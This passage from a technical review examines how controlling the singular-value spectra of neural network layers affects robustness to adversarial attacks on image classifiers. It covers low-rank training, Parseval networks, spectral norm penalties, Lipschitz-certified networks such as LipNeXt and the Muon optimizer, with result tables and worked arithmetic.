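The layer in the third row of the 100-by-100 table has the same rank and Frobenius norm as the one above it, but its uneven singular values raise the spectral norm from 5 to 8. A possible compromise is to keep the rank low but make the singular values more even. Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) do this during training in *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*. Their method, CondLR, writes each layer as U S Vᵀ, where U and V each have r perpendicular columns of length one and S is a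 small r-by-r matrix. After each update, it moves the singular values of S into a narrow band around their root mean square, so that the largest is at most 1 + τ times the smallest. With τ = 0.1, the values 8, 4, 4 and 2 would become about 5.24, 4.76, 4.76 and 4.76.

The table gives results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under the fast gradient sign method, with an l∞ limit of 0.006:

| Training method | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
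|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | None | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 80% | 90.5% | 42.4% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |

CondLR was more robust than plain low-rank training at both compression rates, but it beat the full network only at 50 per cent. Making the singular values exactly equal worked better than making them nearly equal at 80 per cent compression but much worse at 50 per cent, so making them more even doesn't always help. On MNIST, CondLR with τ = 0 beat the full network even with 80 per cent of the parameters removed, scoring 95.1 per cent against 93.3 per cent at a limit of 0.06.

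Savostianova and colleagues justify the method by the condition number, which they calculate from the nonzero singular values only. They argue that the product of the layers' condition numbers bounds the relative sensitivity of the whole network. But for a low-rank layer, the bound holds only if the input lies in the row space. For example, the layer [1 0; 0 0] has a condition number of 1 and maps (0.01, 1) to (0.01, 0). Adding 0.01 to the first entry of the input changes the input by only 1 per cent but doubles the output.

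CondLR may help partly by making training more stable. It builds on low-rank training equations in which the updates to U and V contain the inverse of the squared singular values, so very small singular values can cause erratic steps.

### Evenness as a penalty

Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, replace the strict band with a penalty and let training choose each layer's rank. The penalty is

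R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖_F

where α² is the mean of the squared singular values. It is zero when all the singular values are equal and about 46 for 8, 4, 4 and 2.

The penalty is meant to prevent changes like those seen in one layer of VGG16. In the full network, the layer's stacked kernel matrix had 128 singular values between 0.94 and 1.86. After plain low-rank training, it had 64 between 0.82 and 2.78, so the largest had grown by a factor of 1.49. Halving the number of equal singular values at a fixed Frobenius norm would increase each one by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, so low-rank training seems to have strengthened the directions it kept.

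The next table gives accuracy under a single-step l2 attack of strength 0.3. UCM is a set of aerial photographs. Clean accuracy differed by less than one percentage point within each row.

| Network and images | Parameters removed | Full network | Plain low-rank | Low-rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 94% | 35.0% | 28.7% | 32.8% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 73–75% | 32.1% | 30.3% | 38.1% |
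| VGG16, UCM | 95–96% | 55.0% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| ViT, UCM | 87–88% | 89.7% | 62.5% | 69.9% |

The penalty recovered most of the lost robustness in the VGG networks. The compressed ViT was more robust than the full one on CIFAR-10, but remained 20 percentage points behind on UCM.

Schotthöfer and colleagues also attacked the low-rank networks with perturbations computed on the full VGG16. At a strength of 1, these perturbations reduced accuracy on UCM to 33 per cent for the full network, 76 per cent for the plain low-rank network and 85 per cent for the penalized one. Low-rank training evidently changed the vulnerable directions, but an attacker with access to the compressed network could compute new perturbations for it. The main results for both methods come from single-step attacks, so they may overstate robustness to PGD.

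### Rank, scale or unevenness?

Low rank alone doesn't make a layer more sensitive. In the 100-by-100 table, the rank-4 layer in the last row has the same spectral norm as the full-rank layer in the first row. Rank only limits how many directions a layer can spread a given Frobenius norm across, and a layer can lose some directions without the others becoming stronger.

Larger weights make a classifier easier to fool only if its response to perturbations grows faster than its margins. None of the low-rank experiments reports both quantities, so it is hard to separate the effect of weight scale from that of rank.

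The evidence that unevenness makes a classifier easier to fool is more direct, because at similar compression rates the evenness penalty improved accuracy under attack in all four rows of the last table. But this doesn't isolate the effect of unevenness, because smaller weights also lower the penalty. Halving all the singular values divides R(S) by four without making them any more equal. The mixed results for τ = 0 and τ = 0.1 are another reason for doubt.

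The harm therefore most likely comes from a few directions that a layer amplifies more strongly without a matching increase in the margins. Low-rank training can produce these directions when it compensates for lost ones, and an uneven spectrum makes them stronger. An even spectrum can't remove the problem entirely. For example, a rank-4 matrix with a Frobenius norm of 10 always has a spectral norm of at least 5.

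## Can a classifier be made robust by controlling its spectrum?

Most attempts to control a classifier's spectrum leave the layers at full rank, rather than compressing them, and try to limit how much the network can amplify a perturbation. The network's Lipschitz constant measures this maximum amplification. It is the smallest number K such that two inputs a distance d apart never have outputs more than Kd apart. For a ReLU network, K is the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian over all inputs. Finding K exactly is computationally hard, so researchers constrain something easier, such as the individual layers or the Jacobian at the training images.

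### Pushing every singular value towards 1

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, tried to keep the rows of each hidden weight matrix perpendicular and of length one, which makes all its singular values equal to 1. After every gradient step, they apply a second update:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

Substituting W = U S Vᵀ shows that this update leaves the singular vectors alone and changes each singular value separately:

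σ ← σ + βσ(1 − σ²)

Each step moves nonzero singular values toward 1. With the β of 0.0003 used for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a singular value of 2 drops only to 1.998 in one step, but the effect accumulates. Without the loss gradient, a singular value near 1 would halve its distance from 1 about every 1,200 steps, or three passes through the training images.

Cisse and colleagues plotted histograms of the singular values for a dense CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers of 2,048 units. Their update concentrated the values tightly around 1, while plain SGD spread them widely, with nearly as many small values as large ones. Adding weight decay pushed many values towards zero, especially in the later layers, which fits the earlier account of how weight decay concentrates a spectrum.

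For convolutions, the update acts on the stacked kernel matrix, whose singular values are not the layer's gains. Cisse and colleagues compensate by dividing the output by the square root of the number of positions the kernel covers. In the four-pixel example, scaling the kernel (1, −1) to length one and dividing by √2 gives gains of 0, 0.71, 0.71 and 1. The largest gain is 1, as intended, but the gains are still uneven.

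Residual networks need a further change because they add a block's output to its input. Even if neither path lengthens a vector, their sum can be twice as long as the input. Parseval networks therefore take a weighted average of the two paths, with weights that add up to 1.

The table shows the accuracy of wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 under the fast gradient sign method. The column headings give the length of the perturbation as a share of the image's length, converted from the signal-to-noise ratios in the paper.

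| Training | Clean | 0.3% | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.63% | 90.16% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| Perpendicular rows only | 95.82% | 91.85% | 78.79% | 61.38% |
| Perpendicular rows and averaging | 96.28% | 93.03% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| Standard, with adversarial training | 95.49% | 91.17% | 86.75% | 84.87% |

In this method, the perpendicular rows control the weight spectrum. On their own, they slightly improved robustness to small perturbations but reduced it for the largest. Much of the method's improvement came from averaging the two paths. Even the full method was far less robust than adversarial training at the two larger perturbation sizes, although the comparison favours adversarial training because it used the same single-step attack as the test.

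### Shrinking only the largest singular value

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add a penalty to the training loss that involves only the spectral norm of each layer:

(λ/2) × (‖W₁‖₂² + ‖W₂‖₂² + … + ‖W_L‖₂²)

The derivative of a layer's penalty term is λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, so a gradient step on it shrinks the largest singular value and leaves the others unchanged. If a layer's singular values were 8, 4, 4 and 2, the penalty would shrink only the 8 until it reached 4. Weight decay alone would shrink all four by the same factor, so the largest would stay four times the smallest.

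The method estimates u₁ and v₁ by power iteration. One iteration per training step is enough because the weights change slowly and each estimate starts from the previous one.

Yoshida and Miyato trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 in four ways and compared the spectra of one of its weight matrices. With no penalty, the spectrum was highly skewed towards a few large values. Weight decay and single-step adversarial training made the values smaller but left the spectrum skewed. The spectral norm penalty made the spectrum flat.

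They aimed to improve accuracy on new images and did not measure accuracy under attack. With batches of 4,096 images, the penalty gave the best test accuracy in all four settings. The DenseNet on CIFAR-100, for example, reached 69.7 per cent with the penalty and 67.1 per cent with weight decay. With batches of 64, weight decay did better in two of the four settings.

As described earlier, Roth and colleagues found that a layerwise penalty of this kind gave little protection against PGD.

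### Penalties at the training images

Penalizing derivatives with respect to the input dates back to at least 1992, when Drucker and Le Cun proposed double backpropagation, which Cisse and colleagues mention, to improve generalization. The simplest such penalty is the squared length of the loss's input gradient at each training image.

Training can reduce this penalty without making the classifier more robust. With two classes and a margin m, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the length of its gradient is the slope of the margin divided by 1 + e^m. Suppose an image has a margin of 2 with a slope of 1. In the linear approximation, the boundary is a distance of 2 away, and the loss gradient has length 0.12. Multiplying all the scores by 5 raises the margin to 10 and the slope to 5, so the boundary stays where it was. But the loss gradient shrinks to 0.0002, because the loss is nearly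 flat when the margin is large.

Penalizing the Jacobian J of the scores avoids this problem. The usual penalty is its squared Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F², averaged over the training images. Yoshida and Miyato considered this penalty impractical because differentiating it takes a lot of computation, but a random projection reduces the work. If a is a random unit vector in the space of C scores, the squared length of Jᵀa is on average ‖J‖_F²/C, so one backward pass is enough to estimate ‖J‖_F², while computing it exactly would take C passes.

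The Frobenius norm, however, measures the total amount of stretching and not the worst case. The table compares two possible Jacobians for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with perturbations of length 0.1:

| | Flat Jacobian | Jacobian with one dominant direction |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero singular values | Nine equal to 1 | One equal to 3 |
| Frobenius norm | 3 | 3 |
| Typical change in the scores, random perturbation | 0.005 | 0.005 |
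| Largest possible change in the scores | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The penalty is the same for both, and so is the average response to random noise. But an attacker who finds the dominant direction can change the scores three times as much. The Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm, and with ten classes it is at most √10, or about 3.2, times as large. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it can be up to about 32 times as large. Roth and colleagues avoided the problem by penalizing the Jacobian's spectral norm instead.

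The effect of any penalty applied at the training images also has to carry over to new images. When Yoshida and Miyato trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the loss gradient shrank at the training images and grew at the test images. The network's growing confidence probably explains part of this. It flattens the loss at images the network classifies correctly, but not at those it misclassifies, which are more common in the test set.

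### From a Lipschitz constant to a guarantee

Lower sensitivity at the training images doesn't prove that a given test image is safe. A known Lipschitz constant does. Suppose the scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the l2 norm, so a perturbation δ changes the vector of scores by at most ‖δ‖₂. The vector that turns the scores into a margin, with one +1 and one −1, has length √2, so the margin changes by at most √2‖δ‖₂. No perturbation shorter than

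r = margin / √2

can change the answer. If the two highest scores are 1.3 and 0.7, for instance, the margin is 0.6 and the certified radius r is 0.424, or 108/255.

For a network with Lipschitz constant K, the radius r is margin/(√2K). Computing r takes one pass through the network and no search for perturbations. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasize this advantage in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks.

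A classifier's Lipschitz constant K is not informative by itself. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) repeats an earlier observation that dividing the classifier's scores by K makes the constant 1. This also divides the margins by K, so the certified radii don't change.

The further the computed bound on K is above the true value, the smaller the certified radii. For the ten random linear layers described earlier, the product of the layers' norms is nearly 200 times the true value of K, so the certified radii would be too small by the same factor.

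Orthogonal weight matrices remove this slack. All their singular values are 1, so they have no leading directions that could fail to match, and their product is also orthogonal.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build on this in *LipNeXt*, a network in which every hidden weight matrix is exactly orthogonal. Each update multiplies a matrix by a rotation, computed as the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. To save time, they approximate the exponential by the first few terms of its series. Once per pass through the data, they remove the accumulated error by setting all the singular values back to 1.

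The rest of each block also has to preserve lengths. Hu and colleagues replace the ReLU, which can erase part of a vector, with a function that takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the others unchanged. They also replace convolutions with shifts that move some channels by one pixel. They prove that when the kernel is small compared with the image, a single-channel convolution with wrap-around preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign.

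The absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The Jacobian of each block is therefore orthogonal at almost every input. The Jacobian of the whole stack of blocks is too, so its singular values all equal 1.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the stated one. Hu and colleagues give these figures for CIFAR-10, with l2 radii:

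| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
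| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters has a clean accuracy of 57.0 per cent and a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with only 86 million parameters, has a certified accuracy of 37.6 per cent at that radius with ordinary training data and 40.7 per cent with generated images. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters has a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for an earlier network with 51 million parameters.

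These accuracies are well below those of adversarially trained networks under attack. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a wide residual network with 193 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using l2 perturbations of up to 0.5, or about 128/255. The final network's accuracy was 91.2 per cent on clean images and 70.4 per cent under a ten-step AutoPGD attack of the same size. Trained without generated images, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt had a certified accuracy of only 43.3 per cent at the smaller radius of 108/255.

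An attack can miss a perturbation that would fool the network, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, because an image without a certificate may still be safe. LipNeXt's true robust accuracy at 108/255 could lie between 43.3 and 85.0 per cent. The 27-point difference between its certified 43.3 per cent and the 70.4 per cent measured under attack therefore combines the effect of requiring a proof with any real difference in robustness. A stronger attack would probably lower the 70.4 per cent somewhat.

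Brau and colleagues describe the gap between empirical robustness and formal guarantees as narrowing. The CIFAR-10 figures at least partly support this, since certified accuracy has risen considerably since 2021, but much of the recent gain comes from generated images and larger networks.

### Optimizers that equalize singular values

Muon provides another way to change a network's spectrum, because it gives every direction of a weight update the same strength. Newhouse and colleagues combined it with a "soft cap", which lowers singular values near a chosen maximum and has little effect on small ones. On CIFAR-10, they compared a dense network trained this way with one trained with AdamW and weight decay. Both had a clean accuracy of about 45 per cent, but the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, in a norm that adjusts for layer sizes, was 15.2 for the first network and 7,618.8 for the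 second.

The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as l2 attacks on 2,000 test images grew stronger. Its confidence in the correct class started lower but fell more slowly. Because the clean accuracies matched, this is some of the better evidence that controlling layer spectra can help. But the networks differed in both optimizer and weight constraint, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. An accuracy of 45 per cent is also far below what a good CIFAR-10 classifier achieves.

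Yan and colleagues tested Muon in adversarial training. The table shows clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoPGD for networks that they trained and attacked with an l∞ limit of 8/255:

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 78.6% / 45.8% | 65.2% / 39.6% | 78.0% / 43.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 80.0% / 44.1% | 69.9% / 42.5% | 83.2% / 46.7% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 76.0% / 41.1% | 73.4% / 42.6% | 82.1% / 46.6% |
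| ViT-B | 64.7% / 31.0% | 17.9% / 12.1% | 60.7% / 30.4% |
| ViT-L | 70.2% / 34.3% | 17.0% / 12.9% | 60.4% / 31.8% |

Muon beat AdamW throughout but beat SGD only on the two wide residual networks. SGD did worse on the larger network than on the smaller, which suggests that better settings might have closed the gap. On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against a mixture of l∞ and l1 attacks and tested it on 2,000 images. SGD was also ahead there, with 22.2 per cent accuracy under l∞ attacks, compared with 19.0 per cent for Muon and 7.6 per cent for AdamW.

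The gain on wide residual networks doesn't seem to require equalizing the updates. Sharpness-aware minimization, which perturbs the weights during training to find solutions that tolerate such changes, reached 46.1 per cent on WideResNet-34-10, almost as much as Muon.

Yan and colleagues' theory gives an upper limit on how large the weights can grow. Each Muon update has a spectral norm of about 1 before multiplication by the learning rate, and weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed proportion at every step. The two effects balance when a layer's spectral norm is about 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay. With their λ of 0.0005 and an allowance for Muon's approximations, the limit is about 2,200. The largest spectral norm they measured was only about 55, so the limit is almost no use for assessing robustness.

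They also measured each layer's condition number, σ₁/σₙ. In PreActResNet-18, the average was about 5 with SGD and Muon but grew to about 50 with AdamW. Since the AdamW network was also less robust, they suggest that an even spectrum may matter more than a small one. But the network's lower accuracy under attack may simply reflect its lower clean accuracy. In the table, AdamW kept 61 per cent of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 58 per cent for SGD and 56 per cent for Muon.

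### Does changing the spectrum change the vulnerability?

Smaller spectral norms do not always make a network more robust. In a related experiment on the same PreActResNet-18 architecture, with a mixture of l∞ and l1 attacks, AdamW gave the smallest spectral norms of the three optimizers but the lowest accuracy under attack. Batch normalization may be part of the reason, because it rescales the outputs of many layers, so a layer with small weights can still have a large effect.

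LipNeXt allows a cleaner test because every singular value of its hidden weight matrices is 1, however the network is trained. Adding generated images to the training data raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 43.3 to 54.9 per cent. The extra data changed which input directions the network mapped to which output directions, and therefore how large its margins were.

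Changing a spectrum can still make a classifier more robust. If a constraint lowers the Lipschitz constant and the margins shrink by a smaller factor, every certified radius grows, and no attack within that radius can change the prediction. But lowering the product of the layers' norms doesn't guarantee greater robustness, as Roth and colleagues showed with their layerwise penalty. Their penalty on the Jacobian was more successful, and it doesn't require any particular spectrum in each layer.

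Flattening the spectrum also removes information about direction, because equal singular values don't determine a unique set of singular vectors. In a LipNeXt classifier, there is still a shortest path from each image to a class boundary, but the singular values of the hidden layers don't indicate its direction.
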